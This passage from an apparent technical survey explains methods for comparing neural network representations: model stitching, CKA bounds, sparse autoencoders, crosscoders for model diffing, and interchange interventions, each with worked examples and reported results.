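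Csiszárik's team saw a milder version of this in 2021. As they trained a stitching map on the receiver's outputs, the hybrid network improved while the CKA between the map's output and the receiver's own activations fell.

Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failure of label-trained stitching as evidence that two representations differ, since training with so much freedom should find a good map if one exists. This is reasonable, but training can get stuck, so a failure could also mean that it missed a good map.

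### Different information, same accuracy

A hybrid might use abnormal activations and still show that the sender has the information the receiver needs. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by building senders that use different information from the receiver.

In one experiment, researchers put MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, giving each digit its own colour, so that a network could classify an image by either colour or shape. They trained one network to use colour and another to use shape, then stitched the colour network into the shape network. The stitched network outperformed the shape network at every layer they tried.

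The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers removed the digits. They stitched a sender trained only on patches of plain colour into a network trained on grey digits, and used colour patches as the inputs. The grey-digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the hybrid scored 100% at every layer. They had the same success when they replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, each with a little noise added to make 6,000 examples.

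In another test, the researchers stitched a digit classifier into itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The hybrid learned the shifted labels, especially when the cut was in a later layer, so the stitching map must have made the later layers treat a 7 as an 8.

The next table shows harder cases, for which Smith and colleagues used 50-layer networks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Stylized ImageNet is a repainted version whose surface textures no longer reveal the category, so a network has to rely on shape. The birdsong network classifies pictures of sound recordings, and the hybrid had to classify photographs from ten ImageNet categories. All figures are percentages correct, and the last column shows the score a hybrid needed to count as compatible.

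| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Score to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

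Some stitches failed. The Stylized network never reached the required score as a sender, and the birdsong network reached it as a receiver only at the final layer. Smith's team thinks a stitch succeeds when the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one per class, whatever information the sender used to form them. When they added more noise to the random clusters, accuracy fell. Clustering also explains why untrained networks are a weak control. Their activations aren't clustered by class, so they fail, but a trained network that uses the wrong information would pass.

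Stitching accuracy didn't show which representation was better either. Stitching the colour network's representations into the shape network raised the shape network's accuracy, but at some layers stitching in the other direction also raised the colour network's accuracy.

At the final layer, successful stitching is weak evidence about the receiver for a mathematical reason. Suppose the receiver's final layer multiplies its activations by a matrix *W*, and *V* is the best linear readout trained from scratch on the sender's activations. If the rows of *W* are linearly independent, there is a map *T* with *WT* = *V*, so the hybrid computes exactly what the new readout would. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that under these conditions the best stitch has the same error as the sender with its own best readout, so the receiver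 does not affect that error. The stitch from A into B, where B's readout uses a single unit, is an example.

Success with a label-trained stitch late in the network is therefore almost no evidence of shared computation, because pairs that share nothing relevant pass about as easily as pairs that do. Success at an early layer is better evidence in large networks, since random clusters got under 5% at the first two blocks of the ImageNet network. This may not hold in general, because stitches from unrelated senders worked at every layer of the small digit networks, and Smith's team suspects that longer training might have made the early ImageNet stitches work too.

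### Matching the receiver's activations

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. In their experiments, when direct matching gave a high score, the detector could not distinguish the map's output from the receiver's normal activations. Abnormal outputs received low scores.

They also ran a version of the tests by Ding and colleagues, which check whether a measure responds to damage to a layer but not to differences between random seeds. Across three image datasets and two kinds of network, direct matching scored by accuracy had rank correlations with probe accuracy of 0.86 to 0.92 in the damage test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the seed test. The correlations for linear CKA were 0.63 to 0.90 in the damage test and 0.86 to 0.99 in the seed test. Procrustes distance, which Ding's team had favoured, had no significant correlation in one of the seed tests.

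Direct matching ignores which activations matter to the receiver. It fits the directions with the most variance first, and the stitch from A into B shows the result. Hernandez's team had a similar problem. Their maps trained to imitate the receiver's activations didn't reach high accuracy on the task even after thirty passes through the data, while their label-trained maps needed four. The fitting procedure may also matter. Balogh and Jelasity computed their maps from only 100 images. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* that this puts direct matching at an unfair disadvantage, and they used the whole training set.

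Insulla and colleagues prove a bound that shows when a good fit to the activations guarantees a good hybrid. Let *ε*₂ be the receiver's mean squared error on the task, and let *Ã* be the mean squared error that remains after the best linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's. Suppose also that the receiver's later layers can't stretch any difference in their input by more than a factor *κ*. Then the error of the best linear stitch is at most

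*ε*₂ + *κ*²*Ã* + 2*κ*√(*Ãε*₂)

This bound is the square of √*ε*₂ + *κ*√*Ã*. The first term comes from the receiver's own errors, and the second comes from feeding it approximate activations, an error that the later layers can enlarge by a factor of at most *κ*. If *ε*₂ = 0.04, *Ã* = 0.01 and *κ* = 1, the bound is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If *κ* = 10, it is (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44, which is probably too large to be useful. The more layers the receiver has after the cut, the larger *κ* can be.

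The link to kernel alignment comes from writing *Ã* in terms of the principal components used earlier for CKA:

*Ã* = Σⱼ *μ*ⱼ (1 − Σᵢ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩²)

The symbols mean the same as in the CKA formula, with the sender as the first network and the receiver as the second. CKA sums the same overlaps, but also weights them by the sender's variances and divides by the total. Insulla's team concludes that representations similar in the alignment sense are also similar in the stitching sense, but that the converse need not hold.

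That conclusion holds for *Ã* but not for a high CKA score. Suppose that B outputs the value of its second unit instead of answering yes or no, and that the correct answer is *e*. Then *ε*₂ = 0 and *κ* = 1. A's units explain nothing about *e*, which has a variance of 1, so *Ã* = 1 and the bound on the error is 1. The best linear stitch from A has an error of exactly 1, because it always outputs 0 while the answer is 1 or −1. The CKA of A and B is still 0.9999. From A to C, *Ã* is 0, so the bound guarantees a perfect hybrid even though the CKA is 0.02.

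### Functional latent alignment

Athanasiadis's team tried to keep the good behaviour of direct matching while taking account of what the later layers do. Their method, functional latent alignment, makes the hybrid's activations match the receiver's at the cut and also at later layers, up to the last one before the output. It minimises the average over inputs of

Σₗ *c*ₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) − *g*ₗ(*x*)‖ / ‖*g*ₗ(*x*)‖

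where *h*ₗ(*x*) and *g*ₗ(*x*) are the activations of the hybrid and the receiver at layer *l*, and the weights *c*ₗ add up to 1 (by default they are equal). The term for the cut itself is direct matching. The sum leaves out the output layer so that the map can't learn to exploit quirks in how the receiver separates the classes.

The extra terms matter when later layers amplify a small signal. Suppose B had one more layer, with activations (*t*, 10*e*), between the cut and the output. If a map replaces *e* with 0, its error at the cut is 1/√101, or 10%, of the size of the activations there. At the next layer, the error is 10/√101, or 99.5%, of that same size. Functional latent alignment would detect this failure, while direct matching would score the map at 99% of variance explained.

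One of the team's tests used adversarial images, which carry tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They stitched together two ordinary networks and trained the map on these images. With labels or the receiver's outputs as the target, the map gave the hybrid a resistance to adversarial images that neither network had, but the hybrid lost accuracy on normal images. Direct matching and functional latent alignment behaved much more steadily, and functional latent alignment usually gave the more accurate hybrid. However, when the team stitched ordinary networks into ones trained to resist adversarial images, direct matching usually did better at the deeper layers.

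They also returned to the stitches between distant layers and concluded that the high similarity there reflects how the networks work and isn't just a product of training on labels. This conclusion is closer to Hernandez's first explanation than to Balogh and Jelasity's.

### Do the networks ignore the same differences?

A 2026 revision of the same work is less favourable to functional latent alignment. The team trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour revealed the category. This network was barely better than chance on ordinary images, but it stitched well at deep layers into a normal CIFAR-10 network whichever target the map was trained on, including direct matching and functional latent alignment. Maps trained on any of the targets could also learn to use pixel cues that neither network had seen.

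The revised paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, attributes the result to a limitation of stitching. Ordinary stitching tests whether the receiver can use the sender's activations, but not whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. Unlike the receiver, the colour-pixel network ignores almost everything except one pixel.

The proposed remedy trains the map on generated images. For each training image, the researchers adjust random noise in 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match those for the real image. The training target is the receiver's response to the generated image. If the receiver responds to each generated image as it does to the original, the map learns the right correspondence. If the receiver responds to the generated image as it does to noise, the map learns to produce that response, and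 the hybrid fails on real images.

With this method, the apparent similarity to the colour-pixel network quickly dropped to chance, and the maps almost stopped using unseen cues. It also revealed differences between ordinary and adversarially trained networks that normal stitching had missed. The method can't use true labels as the target, because labels contain no information about how the receiver responds. None of the other targets was best for every type of network. Matching the receiver's outputs failed to recover the identity map when one large Vision Transformer was stitched into itself.

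The stricter test may also be too strict for some purposes. Athanasiadis and colleagues found higher similarity between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones, and they cite earlier work in which each ordinary network ignores its own set of differences between images. Two ordinary networks could therefore process real photographs through matching steps and still score low because they respond differently to images that look like noise. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so we don't know how often either kind of error occurs in language models.

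## Features that recur across models

RSA, CKA and stitching compare whole layers. Researchers can also split each layer into features and check whether the same features appear in both networks. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained separately on similar data learn the same features.

In an early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues matched individual units between image networks that had started from different random weights, and found that some features appeared reliably in several networks while others did not. Wes Gurnee and colleagues later reported "universal neurons", units in different language models whose activations correlate. Single units are awkward to compare, though, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A language model seems to represent more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units.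 Researchers call this superposition.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that takes in a layer's activations for one token (a word or piece of a word) and tries to reproduce them from a short list of features:

*a* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *W*′*a*

Here *x* holds the layer's activations, *a* has one number for each feature, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. There are many more features than units. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 2,304 units per layer, has 16,384 features.

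Training adjusts *W*, *W*′ and *b* so that *x̂* is close to *x* while nearly all the numbers in *a* stay at zero. Some autoencoders enforce this with a penalty that grows with the activations, and others keep only the *k* largest. Each feature has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present in the input, and a direction, its column of *W*′, which it contributes to the layer. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

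Suppose a layer with two units represents three features, with directions (1, 0) for soup, (−0.5, 0.87) for trains and (−0.5, −0.87) for weather. A sentence about trains at strength 2 gives activations of about (−1, 1.73). An autoencoder can take the dot products with the three directions, which are −1, 2 and −1, and replace the negative ones with zero, leaving only the train feature at strength 2. If a sentence has both soup and trains at strength 2, the activations are about (1, 1.73) and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The autoencoder still finds the right two features, but at half their true strength, because their directions are not perpendicular. The method therefore works best when few features are active at once.

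### Matching the features of separate models

In RSA and CKA, the rows of the two matrices correspond because both networks received the same inputs. Features have no such correspondence, since feature 500 of one autoencoder has nothing to do with feature 500 of another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore paired the features first and compared their geometry afterwards:

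1. Run the same text through both models and record each feature's activation on every token.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features share one partner.
4. Put the directions of the remaining features into two matrices, with partners in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
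5. Pair the features at random and compute the scores again as a baseline.

One hypothesis, weaker than full universality, is that individual features differ between models but their arrangement is similar up to a rotation.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, while random pairings averaged 0.009. The RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairings. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model never scored above chance. The method does not guarantee this agreement, because the pairing depends on when features activate and the score depends on their directions. Some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

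However, the filtering typically kept only 10–30% of the pairs. For two Llama models, it kept 7%, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but not how common matching features are.

Lan and colleagues also compared features within a single topic, so that categories would not inflate the score. They shuffled the pairs inside each topic, so a feature for rage could be matched with one for joy but not with one for Tuesday. The table shows their results for the middle layers of two small models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. The last column is a calculation added for comparison.

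| Topic | Features | SVCCA, correct pairs | SVCCA, shuffled pairs | 0.8/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The scores are far above the shuffled scores for every topic. In a comparison of two Gemma models, the difference was also statistically significant for every topic except countries, which scored 0.39 against 0.17 when shuffled (*p* = 0.07).

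The shuffled scores in the last column closely follow 0.8/√*n*, the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* numbers. Shuffled pairs would have scored higher if SVCCA had averaged over many directions, so it seems to have compared only about one direction from each model, probably the one along which the features vary most. For emotions, that could be little more than an axis from pleasant to unpleasant. This would also explain why RSA, which uses the distances between all the features, gave much lower scores than SVCCA for the Gemma models.

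### One dictionary for several models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with around a billion weights, rather than matching features after training. The dictionary is a numbered list of features. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into activations for those features, and its own decoder, which holds its direction for each feature.

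The four models split text into tokens differently, so the team cut the text into stretches that began and ended at token boundaries in every model. For each stretch, the dictionary uses the same 128 features for all four models. In half the training steps, the models' combined activations determine which 128 features it uses, after rescaling to keep the model with the largest activations from dominating. In the other half, one randomly chosen model's activations determine them. Each decoder must reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's feature activations and also from those of the other three.

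The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained on a single model and 76.0% for one earlier method of sharing a dictionary. With 128 features selected separately for each model on the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four. The median correlation between a feature's activations in two models was about 0.79. Ognev and colleagues found correlations 1.8 times as high as those between features matched afterwards across separate autoencoders.

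Some of this agreement comes from the training, which directly optimizes each model's features to reconstruct the other models. The team therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models, training only each new model's encoder, decoder and constants. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat version of one of the original four, explained as much variance this way as with its own autoencoder. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different design, reached 97% of its own autoencoder's level. This is better evidence, although the training still pushed each new encoder towards the features that the original models selected.

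One vocabulary is therefore enough to describe all of these models, but analysing each model alone might not have produced the same vocabulary.

### Different seeds, different features

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Ognev and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that separately trained autoencoders learn mostly different features, even when they differ only in the random seed.

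An autoencoder doesn't simply reveal a fixed list of features inside a network, which is a problem for the universality claim. One autoencoder might have a single feature for soup, while another might have separate features for hot soup and cold soup, and both could reconstruct the activations equally well. The shared dictionary also has two separate features for the word "United".

Unmatched features are weak evidence that two models differ, because two autoencoders trained on the same model may also learn different features. If those autoencoders share only 40% of their features, a 40% match between two different models is as high as anyone could expect. A comparison across models therefore needs a same-model baseline, which random pairing doesn't provide.

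The matches are harder to explain away because those features recurred despite differences in both seed and model. But the strong version of universality, that two models have the same individual features, is hard to test with a tool that produces several different lists of features for one model. The weaker version, that models have similar feature spaces, fits the evidence better. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary from three seeds and found that explained variance differed by at most 0.003 for each model. Reconstruction quality was therefore stable across seeds, but the three dictionaries could still contain different features.

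### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, usually a base model and its chat version. Researchers use it mainly to find differences between the models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Both models receive the same text, and the crosscoder calculates a single activation *f*ⱼ for each feature *j* from the activations of both models. The feature has a separate direction in each model, *b*ⱼ in the base model and *c*ⱼ in the chat model. The crosscoder approximates the base model's activations by Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*b*ⱼ and the chat model's by Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*c*ⱼ, plus a constant for each.

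If a feature matters only to the chat model, its direction in the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore classify features by the relative lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖*c*ⱼ‖ − ‖*b*ⱼ‖) / max(‖*c*ⱼ‖, ‖*b*ⱼ‖))

A feature whose directions have equal length in the chat and base models has Δ = 0.5. If the lengths are 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, Δ is 0.975. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify features above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

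The original crosscoder kept features sparse with a penalty of *μf*ⱼ(‖*b*ⱼ‖ + ‖*c*ⱼ‖) for each feature, where *μ* is a constant. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it.

Complete shrinkage is one cause of this. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 contributes a length of 1 to the chat model and 0.5 to the base model. For simplicity, let the loss for each model be (true length − learned length)² + *μ* × learned length, with *μ* = 1. The learned length that minimizes this loss is 0.5 below the true length, so it is 0.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The crosscoder's Δ is therefore 1, but it should be 0.75 because the base model has the feature at half strength.

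In latent decoupling, a crosscoder learns separate chat-only and base-only features for a feature that both models share. Suppose the shared feature has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Learning it as one feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the sparsity penalty. Learning it as two features that always activate together adds 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. The reconstruction is also the same, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

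To detect these errors, the team calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only feature to add to best fit the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and divided the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Calculating the ratio on the crosscoder's reconstruction reveals decoupling, and calculating it on the reconstruction error reveals shrinkage.

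The fix, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active, here an average of 100 per input. Short directions are therefore no longer shrunk to zero. A pair of twin features takes up two places in this limit instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature. In the table, a feature counts as falsely chat-only if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Base and chat versions of | Chat-only features, original penalty | False | Chat-only features, BatchTopK | False |
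|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

With the original penalty, at least half of the apparent differences between the models were artifacts, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share was just under half. The remaining features were easier to interpret and included ones for several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. For two pairs in which the fine-tuning covered only medicine or reasoning, BatchTopK found no exclusive features.

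For Gemma, the 134 chat-only features are less than 0.2% of a dictionary of 73,728. This probably understates the difference between the models, because BatchTopK is biased towards shared features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ahead of one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The count also depends on the cut-off. If we go by the ratio instead of the lengths, the same crosscoder has 301 features below 0.2 and 2,035 below 0.6. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, the crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that the chat model learned from an old one that the chat model now activates in different contexts.

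### Llama against Qwen

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares two models with different architectures, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. To counter the crosscoder's bias towards shared features, the researchers reserved 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama and 5% for Qwen. A reserved feature can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. Because the researchers chose the number of exclusive features, only the content of those features is a finding. In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false ones.

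The researchers also checked exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They trained a stitching map between the two models and used it to translate a feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered both models by adding the direction to each model's activations while it wrote, and had another AI model rate how similar the effects were.

One of Qwen's reserved features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction produced text resembling propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and adding its direction turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Both features got the highest exclusivity score.

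These findings also varied with the settings and the seed. Across five runs, three of which differed only in the seed, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times. Narrower features for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared twice each, and one about the origins of COVID-19 appeared once. Most of the reserved features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method as a first screening, followed by other tests.

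The researchers also stress that "exclusive" describes a representation, so Llama can encode information about the Chinese government's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's. Even this narrower claim of exclusivity depends on the stitching map. One feature got the top exclusivity score because it made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen presumably has some way of representing islands. The researchers fitted the map mainly by minimizing mean squared error, which can lose low-variance features, as happened in the stitch from network A into network B. A translation may therefore fail because of the map even when both models represent the feature.

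### The same features, put to different uses

Models can use matching features differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well a written description fits each of their shared features in each model. Scores for how clearly a feature responds to its described concept had a correlation of about 0.93 across models, but scores for whether the feature influences the output as described had a correlation of only 0.37. In a separate test, scores for how well features track their inputs had a correlation of 0.52, and scores for their effects on the output had a correlation of 0.48. The team concludes that its models share features but perform partly different computations with them.

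In a crosscoder trained with the original penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly identical directions (cosine above 0.9). Some of these pairs were products of decoupling, but about 60% activated mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent the same concept in the same way but use it at different times.

Two models could activate a feature on exactly the same inputs and still use it differently. For example, two lenders' networks could have identical features for missed payments, but one might subtract 10 points from the credit score for each missed payment and the other 100.

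## Testing whether a shared representation does the same work

A researcher can test what two networks do with a shared feature, such as the lenders' feature for missed payments, by changing it in each network and seeing how the output changes. A variable is part of a network's computation only if changing it changes the output in the way the proposed algorithm predicts.

Observation alone can't establish that two networks use a shared representation in the same way. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that doesn't affect the output. Similarity scores can likewise reflect information that doesn't affect the output.

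### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run of a network into another run and recording how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, the researcher also makes the corresponding substitution in an algorithm that the network might follow and checks whether the two results agree.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. They hypothesize that it computes *x* + *y* in some group of units, *L*, and then adds *z*.

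1. Run the base input (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run the source input (4, 5, 6) and save the activations of *L*.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations of *L* with the saved ones.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. The partial sum changes from 3 to 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one fairly easy test. The table shows what the network would output if *L* held something else.

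| What *L* holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (8, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 15 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 5 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 10 |
| *x* | 9 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the matching digit of (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them gives a sum of 12. The source (8, 4, 0) distinguishes all five possibilities. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source, which is few enough to test them all.

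Larger tasks have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *PLOT* (2026) adds that what counts as a match depends on the task. Geiger's team applied the method to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, using sentences with many quantifiers and negations. The model answered 88.5% of the test correctly and partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task. A recurrent network that answered 46.3% correctly showed no such structure.

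### Variables spread over several units

A variable need not have units of its own. Suppose a layer of the adding network has two units, which hold *s* = *x* + *y* and *w* = *z* in mixed form:

unit 1 = (*s* + *w*)/√2, unit 2 = (*s* − *w*)/√2

The base input gives activations of (4.24, 0) and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (10.61, 2.12). If we copy only unit 1 from the source, the activations become (10.61, 0), which the next layer decodes as *s* = 7.5 and *w* = 7.5, and the output is 15. To get 12, we have to rotate the activations so that *s* and *w* each have their own axis, copy *s* from the source, and rotate back.

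Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. If *Q* is the rotation and *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each dimension to copy and a 0 for the others, the patched activations are

*Q*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Qh*_base + *DQh*_source]

Training changes only the rotation *Q*, so that the network's outputs after patching match the algorithm's. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalizes the method to allow any reversible map in place of the rotation.

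Allowing unrestricted maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's values causes a problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can look up whatever value the algorithm would have for that input. The map can then turn the patched value back into some activation that produces the required answer.

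Their experiments used indirect object identification, a task in which a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The team also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either.

The theorem doesn't apply if the map has to be linear. However, a linear map can fail because the network stores the variable in a nonlinear form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. A useful control is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and see how much better the trained network does. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the map's complexity is also somewhat informative.

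### Model Alignment Search

Interchange interventions can also connect two networks. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, trains one rotation for each network, with a scaling factor, so that the activations that affect behaviour occupy the same few dimensions in both. The method then copies those dimensions from a run of network B into a run of network A and leaves the rest of A's activations alone:

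patched *h*_A = *Q*_A⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Q*_A*h*_A + *DQ*_B*h*_B]

The training includes swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between two runs of the same network. The swaps within a network help the rotation separate the activations that matter from those that don't. A swap succeeds when the receiving network behaves as it would if the copied value were its own. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction, so a pair can't score well if the transfer works only one way.

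In the main task, a network receives between 1 and 20 object symbols, then a trigger symbol, and has to output one response per object followed by an end symbol. If network A has received two objects and network B five, copying B's count into A should make A produce five responses. Grant trained recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the sequence forward from step to step, and small Transformers, which can access every earlier symbol. All of them got more than 99.99% of trials right.

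The hidden states of the recurrent networks and the Transformers were fairly similar by RSA and CKA, but causal transfer between them was poor. A possible explanation from earlier work is that the recurrent network keeps a running count, whereas the Transformer recomputes the count from the whole sequence at each step. Changing the Transformer's activation at one symbol therefore doesn't update its later counts.

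This is an example of networks with similar geometry using different procedures, although the poor transfer depends on patching only one symbol. Grant also describes patching every symbol up to a chosen point, which can transfer information to networks that recompute it. The single-symbol result shows that the Transformer doesn't rely on one stored count, but the two networks may still have matching steps elsewhere.

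The measures disagreed in the other direction on the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed, where RSA was low but causal transfer was high. The low RSA score was partly due to the use of Spearman correlation, since it rose almost to the maximum with Pearson correlation.

Grant also compared the method with model stitching. A stitching map of rank 2 transferred the recurrent networks' behaviour almost perfectly, while distributed alignment search and Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. A stitching map can use information that the sender never uses, and it replaces all of the receiver's activations. It only has to find one activation that works for each answer, whereas a patched subspace has to work with the rest of the receiver's activations.

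A researcher can also test one variable at a time. Grant trained other recurrent networks to respond with the number of objects modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. A single number variable described each network well, but it didn't transfer well between networks trained on different tasks. In another experiment, the count from the original task could be swapped with the number of remaining operations in an arithmetic task, but it swapped less well with the running total. Limiting the running total to the same range of values improved the result, but it still swapped less well than the number of remaining operations.

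A further test used copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Grant had fine-tuned on either toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a non-toxic one. For non-toxic models, it worked about equally well with either kind, so comparing a non-toxic model with other non-toxic models wouldn't identify it as non-toxic.

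### Activations outside the normal range

A patched activation may be one that the network never produces by itself. Suppose the activations for one category fill a circle of radius *r*, and we copy the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge into a point at the top edge. The new point is *r* to the right of the centre and *r* above it, so it lies 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that patching enough pairs produces points outside any shape except a box lined up with the axes. They also measured such shifts in three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

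Some shifts are harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights cancel them. Others make the network use a route that it never uses normally. In an example that Grant and colleagues constructed, a network with four activations feeds three units, and the answer is "A" if the units' total is positive:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

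One normal input of category A has activation (1, 0, 1, 0) and switches on unit 1, and the other has activation (0, 1, 1, 0) and switches on unit 2. The normal inputs of category B have activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) and switch on no units. The average difference between the categories is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which changes the answer to "A". But the change comes entirely from unit 3, which no normal input switches on. When the team moved the patched activation back into the normal range for category A, the answer no longer changed.

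A shift is called dormant if it has no visible effect in the contexts tested but changes the answer in others. Checking every context is impossible in practice.

To reduce the shift between patched and natural activations, Grant and colleagues added a second training objective, which pulls patched activations towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. On a Llama-based language model, small amounts of this objective reduced the shift without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data, training the rotation with a version of this objective alone cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The same rotations worked better on a related task that they had not been trained on. As Grant and colleagues acknowledge, a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden routes.

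This objection matters more for comparisons between networks, because an activation from B need not fall within A's normal range. The label-trained stitches that produced abnormal activations had the same problem. A transfer result is therefore more convincing if the researchers also report how far the patched activations are from natural ones.

### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

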